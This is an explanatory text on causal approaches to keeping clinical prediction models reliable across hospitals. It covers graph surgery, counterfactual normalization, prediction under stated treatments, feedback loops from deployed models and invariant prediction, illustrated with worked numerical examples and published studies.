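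Surgery predicts best where treatment depends little on the patient's condition. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022) prove in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* that its prediction equals the true risk at a site that assigns the treatment uniformly at random. Hospitals don't prescribe at random, so surgery's predictions are normally somewhat off. If a third hospital gave aspirin to 75% of smokers and 25% of non-smokers, close to hospital 1's 80% and 20%, the ordinary model would do better there, with a distance of 0.0001 compared with 0.0025 for surgery.

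### When the training data can't give the answer

In the aspirin graph, the prediction under do(A) reduces to quantities that the hospital has recorded. This isn't always possible. A distribution is *identifiable* if the recorded data and the graph determine it uniquely. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for an identifiable prediction:

1. Replace each unrecorded common cause with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. In the aspirin graph, this puts a two-headed arrow between cancer and aspirin.
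2. List the variables whose mechanisms may differ between sites, and intervene on all of them.
3. For every subset of the other features, check whether the training data identify the resulting prediction. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, does this and returns a formula.
4. Fit every formula found, and keep the one with the lowest error on held-back data from the training site.

The algorithm is sound, meaning that any prediction rule it returns is stable. This is because intervening on a variable deletes all the arrows into it, including the one from its selection node, so no path from a selection node to the target remains. The algorithm is also complete, meaning that if it finds nothing, no stable rule of this kind exists. Any stable set of features corresponds to one of the rules it considers, so the algorithm succeeds wherever feature removal does and in some other cases. These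 results assume that the graph is correct.

#### A case where surgery works and feature removal doesn't

Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Doctors prescribe it more often to patients with arterial damage, which also raises the risk of stroke but isn't in the record. If prescribing differs between hospitals, no set of features is stable, not even the empty one. Surgery still works, using the formula

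P(T | Z, do(A)) = Σ_a P(T | a, Z) × P(a)

where Z is blood pressure and the sum runs over patients on and off the drug.

In a made-up example, half of all patients have arterial damage. Among patients with controlled blood pressure, 20% of those with damage have a stroke, compared with 4% of those without it. One hospital prescribes the drug to 80% of patients with damage and 20% of the others. Among its patients with controlled pressure, the risk of stroke is 16.8% on the drug and 7.2% off it. Half of its patients take the drug, so the formula gives 12%.

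A second hospital prescribes it to 90% and 70%. The risks there are 13% and 8%, and 80% of patients take the drug, so the formula gives 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 8%, or 12% again. The local risks and prescribing rate both depend on policy, but the differences cancel. They would not cancel if arterial damage affected blood pressure, which it probably does.

#### A case where surgery fails

Surgery can fail when a treatment affects the target directly and doctors assign it partly based on something unrecorded. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 10% die in both the treated and untreated groups. One explanation is that the drug does nothing. Another is that doctors give it to the sicker half, whose risk it cuts from 20% to 10%, while the healthier half have a 10% risk without it and would have a 5% risk with it. If everyone took the drug, 10% would die under the first explanation and 7.5%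 under the second. Both explanations produce the same hospital records, so even unlimited records couldn't show which is right.

This situation is common in medicine, and it matters for the pneumonia case. Subbaswamy and colleagues draw a graph for that case in which the policy for sending patients to intensive care depends only on asthma. Under that assumption, recording who went to intensive care would have made a stable model possible. If doctors also respond to signs of severity that nobody records, this record is not enough.

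As a fallback, the algorithm intervenes on the target as well and predicts only from its effects. This also handles diseases whose frequency varies between hospitals. In the aspirin example, it removes P(T) and leaves only P(C | T, A). The predicted risk of lung cancer for a patient with pain is then 89% on aspirin and 80% off it, as if half of all patients had lung cancer. These figures still rank patients sensibly, but a hospital would have to combine them with its own lung cancer rate before using them as risks.

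### Subtracting the effect of treatment

Counterfactual normalization adjusts the measurement instead of the distribution. In the meningitis example, low blood pressure may be a sign of the disease or an effect of beta blockers. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points, a treated patient with a reading of 95 would have had 110 without it. The model uses the adjusted reading of 110, which keeps the medical evidence but removes the drug's effect.

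The method has three steps. First, analysts fit an equation for blood pressure (Y) at the training hospital, where they know who had meningitis (T) and who took beta blockers (A):

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂A + noise

Next, they calculate Y − β₂A for every patient. This doesn't require knowing whether the patient has meningitis, so it also works for new patients. Finally, they train a model to predict meningitis from the adjusted value, leaving out both the drug and the original reading.

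Untreated blood pressure becomes a new variable in the causal graph, between meningitis and measured blood pressure. The measured value is a collider, because untreated pressure and the drug both affect it. The model doesn't condition on the measured value, so the path from untreated pressure through the drug to smoking and meningitis stays closed.

The equation assumes that the drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount in patients with and without meningitis. Graph surgery doesn't need this assumption. Analysts also have to estimate the drug's effect correctly from ordinary records. In the example they can, because smoking influences blood pressure only through meningitis and the drug. If smoking also raised blood pressure directly, or if doctors withheld beta blockers from patients whose pressure was already low, the estimate of β₂ would be wrong.

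Subtraction also works only for recorded causes of the measurement. It can't help if the unstable path runs through something the measurement causes, such as a transfusion that doctors order because of a poor clotting result.

#### A simulated move between hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on simulated patients from two hospitals. Half of the patients had an unrecorded risk factor that raised their probability of the disease from 10% to 70%. At the first hospital, 90% of patients with the risk factor also had a chronic condition, compared with 10% of the others. At the second hospital, those figures were reversed. The time since treatment also depended on the chronic condition at the first hospital but not at the second.

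The disease lowered blood pressure by 0.5 units and the chronic condition lowered it by 0.3. Treatment raised it by 2 units at first, and this effect faded over the following day. Just after treatment, the drug's effect was four times as large as the disease's.

| Model | AUROC at first hospital | AUROC at second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pressure, treatment time and chronic condition | 0.95 | 0.80 |
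| Adjusted pressure alone | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adjusted pressure plus all the original features | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The adjusted model's AUROC was slightly higher at the second hospital, but this difference is chance, because with perfect adjustment it would be 0.96 at both hospitals. Adding the original features back gave the best result at the first hospital but a worse one at the second.

The test favoured the method because the simulated data followed the same kind of additive equation that the method assumes. The baseline, a logistic regression, doesn't naturally represent a treatment effect that fades along a curve, which may partly explain why it performed worse.

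Subbaswamy and Saria also added random errors to the adjusted values. With small errors, the adjusted model still performed better at the second hospital than the model that also used the original features, but with large errors it performed worse, because the errors hid the effect of the disease too. Errors with a standard deviation of about 0.37 units, less than the effect of the disease, would lower the adjusted model's AUROC to 0.80, the same as the baseline.

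Systematic errors in the estimated drug effect may be a greater danger than random ones. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points and analysts estimate 10, every treated patient's adjusted value is 5 points too low. The adjusted value then still depends partly on who received the drug, and therefore on the prescribing policy.

#### The sepsis test

The same paper includes a test on real patients, where the target was sepsis with a blood-clotting problem, which 388 of 27,633 patients had. The researchers adjusted the INR, the clotting measure in their sepsis graph.

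The researchers created the shift artificially by deleting 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from two thirds of the data. They left the other third unchanged. The published rates of sepsis imply that the deletion cut the treated share of patients without sepsis from roughly a third to about 5%, which made treatment a strong sign of sepsis in the biased data. They trained the models on part of the biased data and tested them on both biased and unchanged data, repeating the process 100 times.

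To estimate the treatment effects, they combined an additive equation with a flexible correction for errors in its form. There were few sepsis cases to learn from, so they also specified in advance which treatments and conditions should raise the INR and which should lower it. They then subtracted the estimated effects of treatments, chronic conditions and age.

Because few patients had sepsis, the area under the precision-recall curve was the more informative score. It averages precision (the share of flagged patients who have sepsis) over different levels of recall (the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags).

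| Model | AUROC, biased data | AUROC, unchanged data | Precision-recall area, biased data | Precision-recall area, unchanged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Adjusted INR | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The adjusted model was worse on the biased data and better on the unchanged data. A third model, which used both the adjusted and the original INR, scored almost exactly the same as the ordinary model, so the adjustment helped only when the model wasn't given the original value.

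Part of each drop in the precision-recall area comes from a difference in how common sepsis was, rather than from treatment. Deleting patients without sepsis raised its rate to 2% in the biased data, from 1.4% in the unchanged data, and precision falls when a condition is rarer. If a model catches the same share of cases and wrongly flags the same share of non-cases, a precision of 38% at the higher rate becomes 30% at the lower one, and 45% becomes 36%. This would roughly explain all of the adjusted model's drop and less than half of the ordinary model's. If so, the method did better than it appears from the raw figures.

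But all the patients in this test came from one hospital, and the researchers knew exactly which shift they had created. A real second hospital might also use different doses or give the drugs to different kinds of patients, and the adjustment could then be wrong.

### Three ways to cut an arrow

Feature removal, graph surgery and counterfactual normalization all block the influence of unstable arrows in the graph. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria arrange them in a hierarchy by how precisely they do this.

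| Level | Example | What it cuts | What it needs besides the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditioning | Feature removal | Whole features, with any stable information they carry | Nothing more |
| 2. Intervening | Graph surgery | Every arrow into the unstable variable | An identifiable prediction |
| 3. Counterfactuals | Counterfactual normalization | A single arrow | Usually the form of the equations, such as additive effects |

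Suppose age influences test orders the same way at every hospital, but doctors' responses to signs of sepsis vary between hospitals. Intervening on the test order deletes the arrows into it from both age and sepsis, even though the arrow from age is harmless. A counterfactual method could in principle remove only the arrow from sepsis.

Any stable rule at level 1 can also be written as a rule at level 2, and any at level 2 as one at level 3. A stable prediction may therefore still be possible if no stable rule exists at level 1, but not if none exists at level 3. As of 2022, no algorithm was guaranteed to find a stable level 3 rule whenever one existed.

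The extra precision can also be hard to use. In one example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, the model needs the value a feature would have had if the patient did not have the target disease. To subtract the disease's effect from the measurement, analysts would first have to know whether the patient has the disease, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

#### Stable is not the same as safest

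Graph surgery is the best of the stable rules at levels 1 and 2, but it doesn't always have the smallest possible error at the worst hospital. Van Ommen (2019) studied this in *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting*, using a version of the aspirin example in which cancer directly influences who takes aspirin. He treated the choice of prediction as a game against an opponent who picks the prescribing policy that most harms the predictions.

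In his example, half of all patients have cancer. Among patients who take aspirin, half of those with cancer and all of those without it have pain. He chose these figures for their mathematics rather than their realism. Graph surgery predicts a 33% risk of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has pain. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 41% under the Brier score and 38% under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

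The answer differs between the two scores because each has a different worst-case policy. Under the Brier score, the worst policy gives aspirin to 59% of cancer patients and 41% of the others, compared with 55% and 45% under the logarithmic score. Anyone who wants protection against the worst hospital therefore has to decide first how to measure error. Surgery does achieve the smallest worst-case squared error in some special cases, including graphs like the one in the stroke example.

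### Tests of graph surgery

The 2019 paper that introduced graph surgery first tested it on a simulated version of the aspirin graph, with continuous variables. Surgery's error stayed steady as the prescribing policy changed, while ordinary regression had lower error near the training policy but much higher error far from it. A competing method tried to find stable features by comparing data from ten sites. It kept every feature in 70% of the 500 runs, although the only stable choice was to use none of them. Surgery needed data from just one site, but it was also given the correct graph.

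The paper's only test on real data was to predict hourly bike rentals from temperature, feels-like temperature, humidity and wind speed, using 17,379 hours of records from two years. Subbaswamy and colleagues treated the seasons as sites, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth. They drew a plausible graph, but the true one is unknown.

Surgery had the lowest error of the four methods in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Its error was lower than that of ordinary regression in four tests and higher in the other four. Its largest gain over regression was in the third season of the first year (a mean squared error of 29.9 instead of 32.2), and its largest loss was in the same season of the second year (54.8 instead of 47.7). Averaged over all eight tests, its error was slightly higher than that of regression (34.7 against 33.9), and so was its error in its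 worst season. This is a weak result for a method intended to protect against bad cases. The graph may have been wrong, or the differences between seasons may have been too small for surgery to help.

*I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) dropped the requirement for a complete graph. The method infers a partial graph from data, marking the arrows whose direction the data can't determine, and accepts only predictions that are stable for every graph consistent with that partial graph. Subbaswamy and Saria used it to predict deaths among 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals.

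According to the learned graph, as many as 12 variables might differ in mechanism between the hospitals. Subbaswamy and Saria chose to protect against changes in only two of them, admission type and the time of day of laboratory tests. They did not protect against changes in bicarbonate, a blood measurement, arguing that changes caused by differences in treatment between hospitals are clinically meaningful and should affect the predictions. Deciding which effects of local practice count as spurious is therefore partly a medical judgment.

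The table shows the median AUROC of models trained at the first hospital.

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all 18 features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Stable to the two chosen changes, 13 features | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Stable to all 12 possible changes, 7 features | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Protecting the model against every change made it perform worse than leaving it unprotected, even at the new hospitals. Protecting it against only the two chosen changes improved performance by 0.01 and 0.02 at the new hospitals and reduced it by 0.05 at the first. The researchers also simulated the time of laboratory tests. They linked death with morning tests at hospital 1 and with night tests at hospital 3, so the complete reversal was built in. They used data from all three hospitals to learn the graph, so hospitals 2 and 3 were not entirely new. The final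 model used neither admission type nor test time, so it seems to show the benefit of leaving features out more than that of graph surgery.

The 2022 paper includes a more direct medical test, using the first hospital's emergency visits from the stress-testing study and the same sepsis graph as Sontag's. The researchers simulated a hundred policies for ordering lactate tests by reweighting the patients, and compared an ordinary model with a model from each level of the hierarchy. The level 1 model ignored lactate and whether doctors had ordered it. The level 2 model used the surgery weights described above. The level 3 model was built by repeatedly looking for the most harmful ordering policy and adjusting the model to it.

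All three stable models did better than the ordinary one when the link between sepsis and test orders reversed. The level 3 model had the best worst-case Brier score, but it was only slightly ahead of surgery, which had better Brier scores under many of the other policies. By the logarithmic score, surgery was better throughout. The level 3 procedure was also sensitive to its settings, and its extra precision brought little benefit here. As in the earlier sepsis test, the new hospitals were simulated from one hospital's patients, and test ordering was the only mechanism that changed.

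## Should a model predict risk under a stated treatment?

Graph surgery and counterfactual normalization mainly deal with treatment that a patient received before the prediction, such as the aspirin that masks chest pain. Treatment that starts after the prediction changes the outcome, so the predicted risk becomes partly a forecast of what doctors will do. For example, if a model predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack, some of the patients it learned from will have started taking statins in the second or third year. *Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) calls this treatment drop-in.

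### Three kinds of risk

Suppose that patients of a certain kind have a 20% risk of a heart attack without a drug and a 10% risk with it. (These numbers are made up.) At a hospital that gives the drug to 80% of them, 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% have a heart attack. At a hospital that gives it to 30%, the figure is 17%. For a patient with features X, the risk under current care is

Σ_a P(treatment a | X) × P(outcome | X, treatment a)

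The 12% depends on the hospital's treatment policy, so it is correct only where doctors treat similar patients equally often. The 20% risk without the drug and the 10% risk with it don't depend on how many patients get the drug, so they keep their meaning when the policy changes. A doctor who treated only patients with an untreated risk above 15%, and who mistook the 12% for that risk, would withhold the drug from people whose untreated risk is 20%.

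Risk under current practice can differ greatly from risk under a stated treatment. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, analysed 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old, the estimated risk of dying within ten years was 43% under the transplant practice of the time, and between 59% and 62% if nobody received a transplant. The estimates without transplants may be too high, because doctors tend to choose healthier patients for transplants and the analysis could adjust for only a few measures of health.

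| Risk | Depends on the policy for this treatment? | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Under current care | Yes | Telling patients what to expect, planning care |
| Without the treatment | No | Identifying patients who may need it |
| Under a named treatment plan | No | Choosing between plans |

Untreated risk alone can't show who would benefit from treatment. A patient with a 40% risk that the drug can't lower gains nothing from taking it, so choosing a treatment requires an estimate of the risk under each option.

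Risk under current care is still the right answer to some questions. A dialysis patient who asks about the next ten years probably wants an answer that allows for the chance of a transplant. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that any non-causal model may be futile or harmful, since such a model is meant to predict an outcome, not to establish what would change it. Their objection seems fair for counselling and planning, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe.

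Stating a treatment also only stops the prediction from depending on how doctors prescribe that one treatment. A model of risk without statins usually treats other drugs as part of normal care, so it still depends on how doctors prescribe them. Its features may reflect earlier treatment decisions too, as the donepezil prescription did in the dementia example.

### Why the usual shortcuts fail

Including treatment as a feature and running the model twice, once with "yes" and once with "no", may not show how treatment would change a patient's risk. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The risks of risk assessment*, using a cardiovascular model from New Zealand called PREDICT (unrelated to the breast cancer model of the same name). For a woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the model predicted a five-year risk of 11% on blood-pressure drugs and 8%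 off them. The drugs are unlikely to be the cause of the difference, because women who take them have often had high blood pressure in the past, which the model doesn't include.

Training only on untreated patients would give about the same 8%, because the untreated patients are the same selected group. Other models are trained only on treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

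A model can also misstate a treatment's effect if it includes a feature that the treatment has already affected. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, current smokers appeared less likely to die of COVID-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it attributed part of the harm from smoking to the disease. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers in France almost excluded smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people because of this result.

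### Schulam and Saria's counterfactual models

Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, proposed changing what the model learns to predict. They write Y[a] for the outcome a patient would have under treatment a, whether or not the patient received it. The model should estimate P(Y[a] | X), while hospital records directly provide only P(Y | X, A = a), the outcomes of patients who actually received a. Two assumptions connect them:

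P(Y[a] | X) = P(Y[a] | X, A = a) = P(Y | X, A = a)

The first step assumes no unrecorded confounding, which means that among patients with the same recorded features, those who got the treatment had the same prospects as those who didn't. The New Zealand model doesn't meet this assumption because past high blood pressure affects both the prescription and the outcome. The second step assumes consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of a patient who received treatment a equals Y[a].

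Estimation also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If a hospital sends all its asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care, its records can't show how they would do on a ward. A second hospital that treats some of these patients on a ward could supply the missing cases, so differences in practice can help here, provided that the two hospitals' patients are otherwise comparable.

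Analysts can check overlap in the data but can't test for confounding by unrecorded factors. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) suggests assuming a limit on this confounding and calculating the range of treatment effects possible within that limit. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the paper's system makes no recommendation for that patient.

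#### The experiment with three policies

Schulam and Saria extended the idea to measurements and treatments that occur at irregular times. Their model splits the record into three parts: when something happens, the value of a measurement given the patient's history, and which treatment the doctor chooses. Only the second part, a Gaussian process (a flexible way of fitting curves over time), makes the predictions. An ordinary model of the same form does not account for which treatments come after the time of prediction, so it averages over the treatments that doctors chose in the training data.

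They tested both on simulated patients whose health marker rose for two hours after each treatment. Halfway through a 24-hour stay, each model predicted how low the marker would be at the end if the patient received no further treatment. They trained each kind of model under three treatment policies and tested all of them on the same patients. Policies A and B satisfied the assumptions, while policy C broke them on purpose. The "change" columns show how far the average patient's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved from the score given by the model trained under policy A.

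| Training policy | Change, ordinary | Change, counterfactual | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C | 0.162 | 0.128 | 0.806 | 0.829 |

Under A and B, the ordinary models' predictions for the same patients differed by 8 points on average, while the counterfactual models' predictions hardly differed. Under C, the counterfactual model was also unstable. It changed the ranking of patients more than the ordinary model did, although its AUROC was still higher.

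The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of how often they do. Both models also had the same form as the process that generated the data, which won't be true for real patients. The extra assumption that the timing of measurements carries no hidden information about the patient's health looks particularly doubtful in a hospital.

Schulam and Saria also trained their model on 300 intensive care patients with signs of kidney failure, to predict how the level of creatinine in the blood would respond to dialysis. It predicted better than a similar model without treatment effects. But that comparison used the treatments patients really received, and the researchers say they can't measure the accuracy of the "what if" predictions without a prospective experiment.

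### Borrowing the treatment effect from trials

When analysts can't reliably estimate a treatment effect from hospital records, they can take it from randomised trials. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for cardiovascular disease, using records of 4 million people in British general practice. Its example is Jane, a fictional 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, who is considering antihypertensives (drugs that lower blood pressure).

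The ordinary model gives Jane a ten-year risk of 17.68% with the drugs and 15.32% without them, the same reversal as in New Zealand. Sperrin and colleagues then fitted a model of the form

hazard = h₀(t) × exp(βX + γA)

The hazard is the rate of new cardiovascular events among people who haven't had one yet, h₀(t) is its baseline level at time t, and A is 1 for people on the drugs and 0 for others. The ordinary model estimates γ from the records. The new model fixes γ at a value from published reviews and estimates everything else. When a patient starts or stops the drugs during follow-up, the analysts adjust that patient's hazard by the same factor, which accounts for treatment drop-in.

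This model gives Jane a risk of 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without them. The two figures imply that the drugs multiply the hazard by about 0.723, since 1 − (1 − 0.1725)^0.723 is 12.8%.

Fixing γ makes the direction of the effect sensible, but the size is right only if the published effect applies to these patients and to this model. Trials usually report an average effect, while the model needs the effect among people with the same features. These can differ even if the drug works equally well for everyone. Suppose a drug halves the odds of an event in two equally large groups, lowering the risk from 50% to 33.3% in one and from 10% to 5.3% in the other. Across both groups, the risk falls from 30% to 19.3%, which multiplies the odds by 0.56 instead of 0.5. Hazard ratios have the same problem, and Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the estimates they used are vulnerable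 to it.

#### Counting the drug twice

Jane starts treatment and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. If her doctor enters the new reading, the model gives her a risk of 11.05% on the drugs and 14.96% off them. The only change is that the treatment has worked as expected, so her risk on treatment should still be about 12.79%.

The model has counted the drugs' benefit twice, because the fixed γ already includes the benefit of lower blood pressure and the new reading adds it again. The predicted risk without treatment is also too low, because Jane's blood pressure would presumably rise if she stopped taking the drugs.

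Sperrin and colleagues' simplest solution is to keep using the last blood pressure measured before treatment, which is 140 here. This resembles counterfactual normalization, but uses an old reading instead of an estimated one. Jane's two risks are then the same at both visits, 13.01% and 17.54%.

The solution assumes that her untreated blood pressure would have stayed at 140, which becomes less plausible over the years. It also gives a patient the same risk whether treatment barely lowered their blood pressure or lowered it by 20 points. The old reading is often unavailable. More than a third of the people already on antihypertensives had no recorded value from before treatment, so the analysts had to estimate it.

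Another of their models calculates the benefit of treatment from the change in blood pressure, so it can use new readings. It estimates Jane's risk at 16.88% now, 13.49% if treatment lowers her blood pressure to 130, and 10.74% if treatment lowers it to 120. The model requires a correct causal graph of how blood pressure, weight and cholesterol affect each other and the outcome.

These figures are hard to check because nobody can observe Jane's next ten years both with and without the drugs. Most of the models were well calibrated in the main validation, but it adjusted patients' outcomes using the same treatment effects that were built into the models. The last model was miscalibrated in a more independent check, which reweighted people who had stayed on one treatment strategy. That check was also unreliable, because its effective sample size was small and it reversed some treatment effects.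 The evidence that 17.25% is a better estimate of untreated risk than 15.32% therefore comes mostly from the trials and the causal argument.

### When the model changes the policy

A model that influences treatment causes a distribution shift at its own hospital. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock so that staff can give fluids and hydrocortisone in time.

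In another made-up example, the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients and correctly predicts a 40% risk for each. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others would go into shock. Staff respond to the flags by treating all 100 patients, which prevents half of the 40 cases. Only 20% of the flagged patients now go into shock, so the model appears to have predicted twice the real risk. The share of shock cases that it caught also appears to fall, from 40 of 58 (69%) to 20 of 38 (53%).

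A model retrained on these records would predict a 20% risk for such patients. If staff treat only patients above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and 40 of these patients would again go into shock.

The feedback loop can also make a prediction self-fulfilling. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of patients with lung failure, and the hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients.

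#### Evidence from simulated deployments

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining with real intensive care records from Boston. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and changed some outcomes in the next period as if doctors had acted on its warnings. When they assumed that 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%.

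Prevented deaths probably explain only part of this drop. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly classified as low-risk died of neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths saves four or five patients, while neglect kills about four others. Each extra death lowers the AUROC more than each prevented death does, because deaths are rare and the neglected patients had low predicted risks.

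Vaid and colleagues tried recording which patients' care the model had influenced, and tried leaving those patients out of retraining. Neither method fully restored performance. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* (2023) reports that the researchers still want hospitals to track these patients, because one model's effects can also distort another model's training data. For instance, a model that prevents kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that a later mortality model would be trained on.

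#### Good scores after harm

A high score after deployment doesn't prove that a model benefits patients either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that has offered radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and now wants to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though such tumours respond better to it.

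Suppose that half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. The new policy halves survival in the second group, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

A calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had treated everyone or no one. They prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment, it has made no difference to outcomes. Calibration at both times means that each group's outcomes stayed the same, so either treatment didn't change or the change had no effect.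 Stable calibration may therefore be a bad sign for a model meant to improve treatment.

### Measuring what a deployed model does

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, try to recover a model's true accuracy from records that its warnings have altered. Let D be the outcome, A an alert, and CE the change in the overall rate of D that the model caused. The share of flagged patients who would have had the outcome without the model is

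P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the septic shock example, the model prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.02. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 40%, the original risk. In simulations, corrections of this kind gave estimates close to the true accuracy. But analysts must estimate CE from the treatment's effect and the change in how many patients receive it, which again requires an assumption about unrecorded confounding. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

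Randomisation avoids the confounding problem. A hospital could hide the predictions for randomly chosen patients, although Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult once staff rely on them. Both Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues prefer cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to some clinicians, wards or hospitals and not to others, then compare patients' outcomes. These trials measure whether using the model helps, regardless of its AUROC. They are slow and expensive, and the model or local practice may change before the results arrive. The results also depend on how staff respond to the predictions, so they may not hold at a hospital where staff respond differently.

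Regression discontinuity is a cheaper design for hospitals that treat everyone above a risk threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so the jump in outcomes at the threshold estimates the effect of treatment. Updating the model complicates this, because earlier patients' treatment and outcomes influence later patients' scores, and the same score can mean different things in different months. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calculating what each patient's score would have been under the other versions of the model and threshold, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores.

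A simulated programme referred patients with a high cardiovascular risk to preventive care and adjusted its risk threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30%. Referral raised the probability of attending a preventive visit by an estimated 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and the estimation method requires doctors to follow the threshold strictly.

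## Can stable relationships be learned from many hospitals without a causal graph?

Drawing a causal graph requires knowing how hospital records arise. An alternative is to compare records from several hospitals. If a relationship is the same at all of them even though they prescribe, test and admit patients differently, it probably doesn't depend on those practices and may hold at a new hospital too.

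Stable relationships can be learned this way only if the training hospitals differ from each other in the same way that the hospital where the model will be used differs from them. If the training hospitals all have the same policy for prescribing aspirin, the link between aspirin and lung cancer will look stable, and comparing them can't show that it would change elsewhere. An analyst with a causal graph could mark aspirin prescribing as unstable without having seen a hospital that prescribes it differently.

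### Testing sets of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They assume that for some set of features S, the target Y follows the same equation at every hospital:

Y = a + b × X_S + noise

The coefficients a and b and the distribution of the noise must be the same at every hospital, and the noise must be independent of the features in S. The direct causes of Y meet these conditions if the mechanism that produces Y doesn't differ between hospitals and no unrecorded factor confounds the relationship. Everything else may differ, and the analyst doesn't need to know what differs.

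Invariant causal prediction fits an equation for every possible set of features and rejects the sets whose relationship with the outcome differs between hospitals. It then keeps only the features that appear in every remaining set. With high probability, all of these features are causes of the outcome.

The lung cancer example has four sets to test. Chest pain alone, aspirin alone and the two together all fail because their relationship with cancer differs between the hospitals. Only the empty set passes. This matches the result from the causal graph, but the test uses only data.

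If both hospitals prescribed aspirin in the same way, all four sets would pass. One of the sets is empty, so no feature appears in all four, and the method would report none. When the hospitals are too similar to be informative, the method therefore reports no features instead of wrong ones.

#### From finding causes to making predictions

A developer usually wants accurate predictions more than a list of causes. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and Turner (2015) therefore look for a set of features whose relationship with the target stays the same across sites, and use those features to predict at a new site. They prove that this is optimal in an adversarial setting, where the new site may be as unfavourable as their assumptions allow. They also give examples in which the training sites are varied enough for the method to beat pooling all the data,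 even on average.

The test no longer fails safely when used this way. If all four sets pass because the training hospitals share an aspirin policy, the most accurate set is aspirin and pain together, which is also the most harmful at a hospital with the opposite policy.

Small samples cause the same problem. Suppose hospital 2 gives aspirin to 60% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers, while hospital 1 gives it to 80% and 20%. With 500 patients from each, a standard test would usually miss the difference and accept both features. This may be why one such method kept every feature in most runs of the aspirin simulation used to test graph surgery, even with data from ten sites.

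Sometimes no set of features passes, as when lung cancer is more common at one hospital for reasons nobody recorded. It is also impractical to test every subset of the 100 or more features in a typical intensive care model.

### One representation for every hospital

In an X-ray, the features are pixels, and it makes little sense to ask which pixels are stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that can build new features instead of choosing among existing ones. A neural network turns each record into a representation Φ, and a simple predictor w uses Φ to predict the patient's risk. The goal of training is a representation for which the same w is the best possible predictor at every training hospital.

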